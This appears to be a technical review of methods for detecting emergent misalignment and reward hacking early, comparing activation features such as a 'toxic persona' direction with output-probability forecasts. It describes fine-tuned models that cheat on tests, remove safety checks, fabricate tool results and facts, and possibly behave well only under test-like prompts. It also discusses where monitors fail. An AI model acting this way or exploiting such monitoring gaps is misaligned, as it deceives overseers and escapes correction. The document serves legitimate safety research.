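To measure misalignment, they used 44 prompts from Betley and colleagues, such as "hey I feel bored" and a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second copy of GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5 for evil intent. The misalignment score is the share of answers graded 4 or 5. They discarded refusals and any garbled, off-topic or satirical answers, and drew new ones.

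### Finding the toxic persona feature

The internal measure comes from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few learned directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $z_j$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features, at most 64 of which could be active on any one token. Wang and colleagues trained it on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, which has had no chat training, because they expected the relevant concepts to form during pretraining.

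They then narrowed the features down in four steps:

1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on the 44 prompts and calculated how much each feature's average activation had increased.
2. They averaged the increases over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features with the largest.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features, which means adding a multiple of $d_j$ to the activations at every token, and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned behavior.
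4. They adjusted the strength for each of the 40, so that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

The feature with the strongest effect ranked tenth by increase. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responds to prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by having the model play an unscrupulous character. Wang and colleagues therefore call it the toxic persona feature. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction reduced their misalignment. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), this steering almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

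This is good evidence that the feature affects behavior. The paper also gives a plausible reason why fine-tuning would strengthen the feature. Activating it in the original model lowered the loss on all the datasets of incorrect advice and raised the loss on almost all the datasets of correct advice. So training on bad answers can lower the loss by making the model more like this character, who also behaves badly in other contexts.

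### A rise at 5% bad data

For the early-warning experiment, Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in different proportions, in sets of 6,000 examples, for both code and health advice. The bad health advice was subtly wrong. Mixtures with 25% bad health advice or 75% insecure code were enough to cause mild misalignment. In both fields, the toxic persona feature had already risen substantially at 5% (300 bad examples), where the misalignment score was still 0%.

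"Earlier" here means with a smaller amount of bad data, because each point on the curve is a different model that has completed its fine-tuning. The result doesn't show whether the feature changes at an earlier training step than the behavior. Testing that would require measuring both repeatedly within a run, and a full run takes only about 94 steps at the paper's usual batch size. The paper includes training curves for one fine-tuning run and one reinforcement learning run, but it doesn't give a step at which the feature rises in either.

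The models trained on 5% bad data also did not later become misaligned. Separate models trained on more bad data did. If the alarm is meant to predict broad misalignment in the model being monitored, an alarm at 5% may be a false alarm.

Further training on the same mixture might never make such a model misaligned. Wang and colleagues also found that a misaligned model recovers quickly when trained on good answers, and about 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment score down to 0.1%. So a model trained on 19 good answers for every bad one may settle at a slightly raised level of the feature. One could test this by training the 5% models for longer, or by training several copies on each mixture and checking whether those with the highest feature readings become misaligned first.

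In the recovery experiments, training the insecure-code model on good health advice lowered its misalignment score to 0.5%, but the feature stayed above its original level. A single reading that finds a raised feature and a score near zero therefore can't show whether a model is becoming misaligned or recovering.

The feature may be more useful as a detector of bad data, a use that Wang and colleagues suggest among others. Someone who finds it raised after fine-tuning has a reason to inspect the dataset, even if the model would never have become dangerous. For this purpose, the alarm at 5% is correct. But the feature should then be compared with other ways of finding bad data, including reading a sample of it. A random sample of 100 examples from the 5% mixture has only about a 0.6% chance of containing no bad ones.

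### What a score of zero rules out

How much the feature adds also depends on how many answers went into the score of 0%. Wang and colleagues don't state the number of answers per prompt in their description of the test, but some of their results allow an estimate. They describe the 0.1% that remained after recovery as a single ambiguous case. If that means one answer, the total was between about 670 and 2,000, allowing for rounding. For three prompts, they report that 28%, 8% and 8% of answers were misaligned, which would be seven, two and two out of 25. At 25 answers per prompt, the 44 prompts would give 1,100 answers, and one answer would be 0.09% of the total.

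The exact bound that 3/n approximates then gives different limits, depending on what one wants to know:

| Quantity | Independent observations | Highest value compatible with zero |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate of misaligned answers on the 44 prompts | 1,100 answers | 0.27% |
| Rate on any one of the prompts | 25 answers | 11% |
| Share of similar prompts that always produce a misaligned answer | 44 prompts | 6.6% |

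The values are 95% upper bounds, and the last row treats the 44 prompts as a random sample of possible prompts. On the prompts themselves, a score of zero is fairly strong evidence that misaligned answers are rare. But a rate of 0.1% would still produce a score of zero a third of the time. A deployed chatbot that failed at that rate would fail a thousand times in a million conversations of this kind. The 5% models could therefore already have been misaligned at a low rate, and a larger sample might have revealed it. (One can also estimate the probability of rare bad answers from output probabilities, without waiting for one to appear in a sample.)

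The misalignment score also misses smaller changes because it counts only grades 4 and 5. If a fifth of the answers moved from grade 1 to grade 3, the average grade would rise from 1.0 to 1.4, but the score would stay at 0%. Wang and colleagues already had the grades, so they could have plotted the average without collecting more data. The average might have moved at 5% bad data too.

They also resample unusable answers, which removes another possible warning sign. They note that misaligned models often give satirical or absurd answers, and several of the ten features they selected concern sarcasm. Resampling these answers makes the score a cleaner measure of malicious intent, but the share of discarded answers would be worth plotting separately for early warning.

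### Insecure code before malicious answers

Wang and colleagues also tested the models trained on mixtures of good and insecure code with a wider set of 179 prompts, covering several kinds of bad behavior. As the share of insecure code increased, the score on a test for vulnerabilities in the model's own code rose above its baseline first. They infer from this behavioral result that narrow misalignment may emerge slightly before broad misalignment.

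This sign also comes from counting answers, but the behavior counted is the one the data teaches directly. If a model trained on the 5% mixture reproduced its training data, about 5% of its answers to coding requests would be insecure. A sample of 100 answers would then have a 99.4% chance of including at least one insecure answer. The original model also writes some insecure code, so a real test would need a larger sample to detect the increase.

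The paper doesn't discuss whether code vulnerabilities rise at a smaller share of bad data than the toxic persona feature does. That comparison matters more than the one with the 44-prompt score, because anyone who fine-tunes a model on code would naturally test its code. The feature would have an advantage when nobody knows which narrow behavior to test, or when the behavior is hard to test, as with subtly wrong medical advice that only a doctor would recognize.

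### A reward-hacking model that scores zero

The second example of early warning involves reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on automatic tests, for instance by altering or skipping them. The model scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 prompts, yet its toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. Wang and colleagues call this suggestive evidence of an early warning.

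But other tests showed that the model's behavior had already changed. The model was more likely than the honest model to claim results from tools it couldn't use, to remove safety checks when they conflicted with its task, and to invent facts about events after its training data ended. The feature was ahead of the 44-prompt test only because that test measured a different kind of misbehavior.

The feature is also only partly connected with these behaviors. Steering the original GPT-4o with it made the model sabotage safety checks and invent facts more often, but did not increase false claims about tools. Wang and colleagues found a separate feature for those claims, which was most active on conversations in which one character deceives another. The toxic persona feature may therefore have indicated that something was wrong without identifying the specific problem.

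Choosing an alarm threshold would also be hard. The feature was more active in the reward-hacking model than in models trained on secure code, but less active than in the broadly misaligned ones. A threshold just below the level of the misaligned models would miss the reward-hacking model. A lower threshold would catch it, but might also flag models that never become harmful in any way.

### A feature chosen from misaligned models

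Wang and colleagues report that the change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separates aligned from misaligned models across the fields they examined. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they chose the feature using nine models they already knew to be misaligned. They looked for the features that increased most in those models, then kept the ones that produced misalignment when steered. The models trained on mixtures were not among the nine, so the rise at 5% is not circular evidence. But someone monitoring for a new kind of misbehavior would not have models already known to show it, and so could not choose a feature this way.

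To make the search more realistic, they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature then ranked 58th out of 2.1 million, and three features related to sarcasm ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. An auditor who read the top 100 would probably notice them. However, this ranking averages over nine datasets containing only bad examples, and the toxic persona feature might rank much lower in a model trained on a mixture with 5% bad examples. The auditor would also have to decide which of the other features in the top 100 were harmless.

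The feature doesn't detect some changes. A version of GPT-4o without safety training already scored 7% before fine-tuning, partly because it sometimes recommended suicide to users who asked for help with ordinary problems. Fine-tuning it on harmless text written by people raised the score to up to three times that level, while its answers stayed coherent. The toxic persona feature was not very active in the resulting models. Wang and colleagues regard this as a different phenomenon from emergent misalignment, but a developer would still want a warning of it.

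OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 features at the opposite end of the ranking. Reactivating some of them made misaligned models behave well again, so emergent misalignment involves losing some features as well as strengthening others. A monitor that tracked only the toxic persona feature would miss a model that had only lost the helpful ones.

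### The likelihood of a misaligned answer

A continuous behavioral metric is possible even for open-ended questions. One can write a good and a bad answer in advance and measure how probable the model finds each. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, did this with three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, they calculated the mean log-probability per token,

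$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and defined the model's preference for misaligned answers as

$$S = q(y_{\text{misaligned}} \mid x) - q(y_{\text{aligned}} \mid x).$$

After fine-tuning, $S$ had risen by an average of 0.41 to 0.47 on the 50 pairs of answers used for exploration, and by about 0.29 on ten other pairs. It rose for nine of those ten pairs in each of the three models. A judge model classified 27% to 35% of the models' own answers to 168 other prompts as misaligned.

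This metric has an advantage over counting because it involves no sampling. The same model always gives the same value, apart from rounding errors, so even a very small change can be measured. A shift of 0.29 per token is large. If both answers are 100 tokens long, it multiplies the odds of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one by $e^{29}$, or about four trillion.

$S$ can't be read as a rate of misbehavior, because any particular answer of 100 tokens is extremely improbable and the rate depends on the total probability of all the bad answers a model could give. On nine test prompts, the three fine-tuned models had average preferences of −0.009, 0.013 and −0.022, so they favored neither answer. But when they wrote their own answers to the same prompts, 39%, 51% and 42% were misaligned. An observer waiting for $S$ to become clearly positive would have had no warning. The useful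 signal is the rise in $S$ from the original model, and it has to be compared with the change in models fine-tuned on good data, since any fine-tuning shifts the probabilities of fixed texts.

The choice of answers may also exaggerate the rise. The medical model wrote both answers in every pair, which Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge may bias the results. They also selected pairs whose answers clearly differed in alignment. A developer monitoring a new run would need answers written beforehand, perhaps by another model, and the preference might change less with those.

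Haseeb and Tahir also measured an internal change on the ten pairs. They subtracted the average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers to get a direction, then measured how far fine-tuning had shifted the activations at the end of each prompt towards it. In layer 23, the shift was positive for all ten prompts in every model, compared with nine of ten for the log-likelihood preference. The difference is too small to favor the internal measure, especially since they chose layer 23 for its large, consistent shift on these same prompts.

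This comes close to the comparison that the early-warning claim needs, but Haseeb and Tahir compare only the original model with finished ones, and Wang and colleagues don't report log-likelihoods of misaligned answers. Neither paper plots a feature's activation and this log-likelihood at the same checkpoints, so we can't tell which changes first. We also can't tell whether the log-likelihood preference would have risen at 5% bad data, as the toxic persona feature did.

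*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* ranks features in Llama-3.1-8B by how much steering with them changes the probability of a misaligned option in multiple-choice questions. Measuring that probability without steering during a fine-tuning run would give another continuous metric that takes little compute.

### When the change happens during training

Some studies follow a model through fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, note that Betley and colleagues had already examined how the probability of misaligned answers changes over training steps. Zhang and colleagues relate misalignment to another continuous metric, the loss on the narrow training task. In most of their runs, misalignment rose as the loss fell, roughly following the logarithm of the loss. They also tried several learning-rate schedules, but none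 gave a clearly better-behaved model at the same or a lower loss.

Training loss could therefore help predict how misaligned a model will become, if we already know that the data causes misalignment. Loss alone can't show that, since it also falls when a model trains on good advice. In some of their runs, loss fell quickly and then levelled off, which makes it hard to tell one stage of training from another.

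In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) made the internal change easier to observe by making it as small as possible. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a tiny addition to one weight matrix. During training, this addition changed abruptly, with a corresponding transition in behavior. This suggests that the two changes have a common cause, but it doesn't clearly show that the internal change came first.

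In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Arnold and Lörch (2025) measured how the whole distribution of a model's outputs changed during fine-tuning, a much finer comparison than a count of bad answers. They also had a language model judge the outputs on properties described in plain English, such as alignment and verbosity. They call these properties order parameters, after the physics term for quantities that distinguish phases of a material. The behavioral transition came later in training than the peak in the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient.

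This is some of the better evidence for an internal lead, because the behavioral side isn't limited to a thresholded score. But another behavioral metric may change as early as the gradient norm. In plain gradient descent with small steps, the training loss falls at a rate of

$$\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{dt} \approx -\eta\lVert g\rVert^2,$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate. If the learning rate is constant, the gradient norm therefore peaks exactly where the training loss falls most steeply. The optimizers used for language models complicate this relation, but the loss on the narrow task probably contains much of the same information. The delay may then be mainly between learning the narrow task and generalizing from it, as with insecure code and malicious answers. A peak is also recognizable only after it has passed, which shortens the warning.

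Nghiem and colleagues tested timing more directly with an activation monitor, whose alarm usually came at the same checkpoint as the harmful behavior. The behavioral measure was again a score for harmful answers, so a log-likelihood preference could have changed before either the alarm or the score.

### Activations as predictors and detectors

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, simplifies the search for a feature. They describe a trait such as evil or sycophancy in words and have a model produce answers with and without it. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets of answers. When fine-tuning shifted a model along this vector, its answers also tended to show more of the trait, as scored by a judge model. Before any fine-tuning, they could also use the vector to flag training examples likely to strengthen the trait.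 They compared the shifts with the judge's scores, so the correlation doesn't show whether the vector reveals a change before log-probabilities do.

For four small models, Syed (2026, *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*) constructed a direction from the difference between each original model and a version fine-tuned on insecure code. The direction separated the two versions' activations with 99.6% accuracy on 115 prompts unrelated to coding. On the same prompts, 37% to 66% of the fine-tuned models' answers contained code or referred to insecure programming, compared with 3% of the original models' answers. The activations therefore distinguished the versions on many prompts where the answers did not.

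However, Syed used the same 115 prompts to calculate the direction and to test it. The behavioral metric is also coarse because it records only whether an answer contains code-like text. The probability that an answer starts with code might have separated the two versions almost as well. Code in an answer to an unrelated question also isn't necessarily malicious. Wang and colleagues would classify most of these answers as off topic and discard them.

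As a control, Syed fine-tuned a model on secure code. The same method separated this model from the original with 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, and an effect size of exactly zero. But any effective fine-tuning should shift the activations a little, so the secure-code training may not have taken effect in the model Syed measured. If so, the control can't show that the direction is specific to insecure code. Syed also studied only finished models, so the results can't show any lead time.

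Zhang and colleagues tried to predict misalignment from activations recorded before fine-tuning. They ran two earlier versions of the model, the pretrained one and the chat version, on many questions and measured how strongly the activations on each question pointed in each of 150 directions. They used a linear model to predict from these values how harmless a judge would find the fine-tuned model's answers to each question. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation in harmlessness between questions.

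They also tested a behavioral predictor, the judged harmlessness of the pretrained model's own answers. On the larger question sets, its average correlation with the later scores was about 0.30, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation. The activations seem to predict the scores much better, but they provide 150 numbers per question, while the behavioral predictor provides one. A fairer behavioral predictor would use many output probabilities per question, or at least the question's wording, since a request about weapons and a request for a recipe will receive different scores.

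The prediction shows which questions a misaligned model will answer worst, but not whether fine-tuning on a given dataset will make the model misaligned, so it is not yet a warning. To fit the linear model, Zhang and colleagues also needed judged answers from models that had already gone through the fine-tuning. A developer could use the linear model before a new run only if the relation carried over from earlier runs on other data.

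## Forecasting rare behavior from output probabilities

When a test finds no bad answers, the true failure rate could be one in ten thousand or one in a billion. Tests found none in the fine-tuned models whose toxic persona feature had already risen. Researchers can tell such rates apart, mostly by using model outputs, and can forecast failures among far more queries than they can test. Showing that an internal measure gives earlier warning requires comparing it with these methods as well as with a count of bad answers that stays at zero.

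### Sampling until an answer passes

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu et al., 2023) introduces PassUntil, a method for detecting abilities in models too weak to show them on an ordinary test. PassUntil draws answers to a question until $r$ of them pass an automatic check, then records the number of draws $K$. The natural estimate of the pass rate is $r/K$. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 tries will almost certainly score zero on a test with 1,000 draws, but PassUntil keeps drawing until the model succeeds.

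Hu and colleagues set $r$ to 1 or 2 to save computation, so each estimate is rough. With $r = 2$, 95% of estimates will fall between about a third of the true rate and eight times that rate. That is precise enough to distinguish a rate of one in 100,000 from one in 1,000, but detecting a 20% rise would require averaging over many questions. The method also assumes that random guessing never succeeds, which rules out multiple-choice questions.

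At a pass rate of one in a million, PassUntil needs about a million draws for each success. If the answer is a fixed string of tokens, one can instead calculate its probability by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each successive token. This takes a single run of the model, however improbable the string is.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses output probabilities to forecast a model's failures in deployment from a test with far fewer queries. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's answer shows a given behavior. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. A million user queries will probably include some that are more dangerous than any of the thousand in a test, so the forecast depends on how the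 highest probability grows with the number of queries.

Extreme-value theory describes how the largest values in a sample behave. For many different distributions, they approach one of three standard patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the share of values above a high threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises. They apply it to a transformed elicitation probability,

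$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which has no upper limit as $p$ approaches 1, so the extrapolation can never produce a probability above 1. If $Q_\psi(n)$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q_\psi(n) + b.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger $n$. They expect the Gumbel pattern partly because searching through more queries resembles more training, and language models' loss falls as a power law with training.

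To simplify, suppose we fit the line to two points instead of ten. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is $10^{-4}$ and the tenth highest is $10^{-6}$. About one query in 100 then reaches $10^{-6}$, and about one in 1,000 reaches $10^{-4}$. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 therefore shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, each further tenfold increase in queries shrinks it by a third of its current value.

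| Queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

If the other test queries lie on the same line, a test that samples one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would produce a bad answer only about once in 6,000 runs. Yet the forecast is that a million queries will include at least one query to which the model gives a bad answer about once in every 15 tries.

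The result is sensitive to which queries are sampled. If the most dangerous of the 1,000 queries had a probability of $10^{-5}$ instead of $10^{-4}$, the forecast for a million queries would be 1 in 780. Fitting ten points reduces this problem, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on the sample.

### How large the errors are

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each question and split these into small test sets and large simulated deployments. The method fits a line to the ten highest test scores, while their baseline fits a normal distribution to all of them. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude.

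| Quantity forecast | Gumbel line | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Accuracy improved with larger tests. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are a concern because they give false reassurance.

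The errors were much smaller for behavior that was less rare. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under thousands of system prompts (instructions that set a model up for a particular use). Even when no prompt in the test had raised the probability of the misaligned option above 50%, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.19 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 1.5), compared with 0.28 for the baseline.

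These forecasts extrapolate to more queries of a fixed model, so they don't predict what will happen later in training. But a developer could repeat the test at every checkpoint and plot the forecast for a million queries. In the example above, the forecast would already have reached 1 in 15 while the count of bad answers was probably still zero. Jones and colleagues didn't track any internal measure, so their experiments can't show whether one would have risen sooner.

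*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the method by fine-tuning models to make their worst failures easier to forecast. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts cause extreme resource consumption in ten open-weight and two frontier models. The estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, which is a problem for Jones and colleagues' method because it assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

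### Searching for inputs or extrapolating from activations

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods that search for inputs leading to a rare output with methods that extrapolate from activations. It tested them on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal strings and Spanish tokens. The task was to estimate how often a model would give a particular token the highest probability. The true rates, measured by running each model on 4.3 billion random inputs, ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for random sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

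The search methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from an altered distribution $q$ that makes the target token more common, then correct for the change:

$$\Pr(\text{target}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{model outputs target on } x\}\right],$$

where $p$ is the original distribution. If 10% of the altered inputs produce the target, and each of these was 10,000 times less likely under the original distribution, the estimate is $0.1/10{,}000$, or one in 100,000.

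The better of the two activation methods records the activations just before the output layer on ordinary inputs. It splits each activation into a part along a direction that favors the target token and an uncorrelated remainder. It then pairs every first part with every remainder, turning 65,536 recorded activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and calculates the fraction that would produce the target. This is accurate only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. The other activation method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

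Both importance-sampling methods did better on average than both activation methods. The bell-curve method was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. But the importance-sampling methods were not purely behavioral, because they used gradients to choose which input tokens to change. The gradients only guide the search, and Wu and Hilton point out that any way of finding failures would work if one can calculate $p(x)/q(x)$. The result therefore favors searching for actual failures over extrapolating from activations, but it doesn't show how well someone could do without access to the weights.

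The scoring also helped the search methods. When a search finds no successful input, its estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for that, so they adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates of other tokens, which would be unknown in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) drops the adjustment and uses a rule that stays finite at zero. It also adds an activation method, which moves a population of artificial activations towards the target in stages. If 10% of the population passes each of six stages, the estimated probability is $0.1^6$, or one in a million.

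When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the older activation method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older activation method beat the new one because the older method tends to overestimate. Activation methods therefore did not stay behind after the 2024 result, and the best choice depends on whether a missed failure or a false alarm is worse.

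Wu and Hilton also give a theoretical case in which extrapolation should outperform search. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. No feasible search could find an input that produces a given hash, but anyone who understands that the function behaves randomly can estimate that hash's probability as $2^{-256}$.

Access to a model's internals can also improve behavioral estimates. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell et al., 2026) steers a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then uses importance sampling to estimate their probability in the unsteered model. This produced much smaller errors than plain sampling, especially for rarer answers. A developer who has the weights could therefore use them to build a stronger behavioral metric to compare with an internal warning measure.

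### Predicting whether a rare behavior will grow

Even an exact estimate of a small probability doesn't show whether the probability will rise. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) forecasts the growth of abilities by fine-tuning models that don't yet show them. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and with more data it appears in still weaker ones. In a made-up example, an ability appears after 10,000 fine-tuning examples in a model pretrained with one unit of compute, after 1,000 with two units, and after 100 with four. If the trend continued, a model pretrained with eight units would need only about ten examples, which might fit in a prompt.

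According to Barez and colleagues, this method can predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute will have an ability. It counts correct answers, so it is a behavioral test, although it requires permission to train the model. It may also reveal a partly learned skill that doesn't affect the model's ordinary outputs, the case in which internal measures are most likely to have an advantage. However, fine-tuning on a lot of data may teach the skill from scratch, so success afterward doesn't prove that the skill was already forming.

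Berti and colleagues describe work by Zhang and colleagues (2024) in which scores on small, simple proxy tasks correlated with abilities that emerged later. Emergent abilities were harder to predict than others but still partly predictable.

More recent work tries to forecast reward hacking. Barez and colleagues report that Abahana and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to measurements from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate reward model scores the answers of the model being trained. The fitted model predicted future reward hacking with a ROC-AUC of 0.82. This means that 82% of the time, it would give a higher risk score to a randomly chosen case followed by hacking than to a randomly chosen case that wasn't. Guessing would achieve 50%. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch only about 36%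 of the cases followed by hacking.

The forecast draws on at least three kinds of measurement:

| Measurement | Behavioral or internal |
|---|---|
| Output diversity | Behavioral |
| Policy drift, the model's distance from its starting point | Behavioral if it compares output probabilities, internal if it compares weights |
| Reward-model uncertainty | Concerns a different network, and can come from disagreement between several reward models' scores |

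None of these measurements has to come from the activations of the model in training, so the result supports behavioral forecasting at least as much as internal monitoring. Barez and colleagues don't say how much each measurement contributes or how many steps of warning the forecast gives.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found a behavioral warning by questioning the model. They trained coding models by rewarding them for passing an incomplete set of tests, so a program could pass without solving the problem. At each checkpoint, they asked the model whether a given program solved its task, whether the tests would accept it, and how to exploit any difference. Other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5.

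The grades rose before hacking became frequent, and adding them to the current hacking rate improved predictions of later hacking. Beigi and colleagues also found directions in the activations that correspond to the three questions, but they derived these directions from the graded replies. Showing that activations give earlier warning would require finding that they change before the replies do.

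A model that hacks more often before training can still take longer to reach the onset of hacking. *SimHack* (2026) defines onset as the first step at which at least half of a model's sampled attempts are hacks. One model hacked more often than another before training but took substantially longer to reach onset. The same starting model also reached onset at very different times under different training recipes. Internal measures of the starting model can't predict this difference either, because its weights contain no information about the rewards and data it will receive. Internal signals measured during training can also mislead. For example, the commutator defect rose in networks that never generalized.

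### What output probabilities can miss

A developer must specify a bad output before estimating its probability. Jones and colleagues wrote a target sentence for each of their 19 questions, and a developer who hadn't thought of one of the dangers in those questions couldn't have estimated its probability. Many internal measures, including the toxic persona feature, share this problem. General signals don't require anyone to name a behavior, but they also don't identify what is about to change. This is true of internal signals, like the local learning coefficient, and behavioral ones, like the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of successive checkpoints.

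A model can also perform the same act with many different wordings. If it gives each token of a 20-token sentence a probability of 0.5, the sentence has a probability of about one in a million. If 10,000 equally likely sentences express the same thing, the probability of the act is about 1%. Training could make the target sentence less likely while making the act more common.

Jones and colleagues checked how much this matters by drawing at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and searching each answer for a keyword that indicates the behavior. The highest probabilities often still fell roughly on a line, and in 75% of cases the forecasts correctly predicted when the maximum would exceed 50%. But this check required about a million answers, and the keyword can also appear in harmless answers. Wu and Hilton suggest using another model to decide whether an output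 counts as the behavior, for example by having GPT-4 look for a bug in a program. This covers different wordings but usually also requires sampling complete answers.

Internal measures may have an advantage here. The rise of the toxic persona feature after several kinds of bad advice suggests that a direction in the activations can respond to the meaning of an answer regardless of its wording. A monitor would still need testing on wordings that weren't used to choose the direction.

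A model may also behave well only when a prompt looks like a test. Its output probabilities on test prompts would then reveal little about its behavior in deployment, and Jones and colleagues didn't study this case. Wu and Hilton propose estimating the chance of a catastrophic action over a distribution of inputs wide enough to give nonzero probability to anything the model might encounter in deployment. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't cause one by accident, or the estimate would include harmless errors.

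Activations recorded on test prompts have the same weakness if the harmful computation happens only in deployment. But if a dormant mechanism leaves traces in the activations on ordinary prompts, an internal measure could detect it when sampling could not. The comparisons between activation methods and importance sampling don't test this, because they involve single tokens in transformers with at most four layers, not models that hide what they would do.
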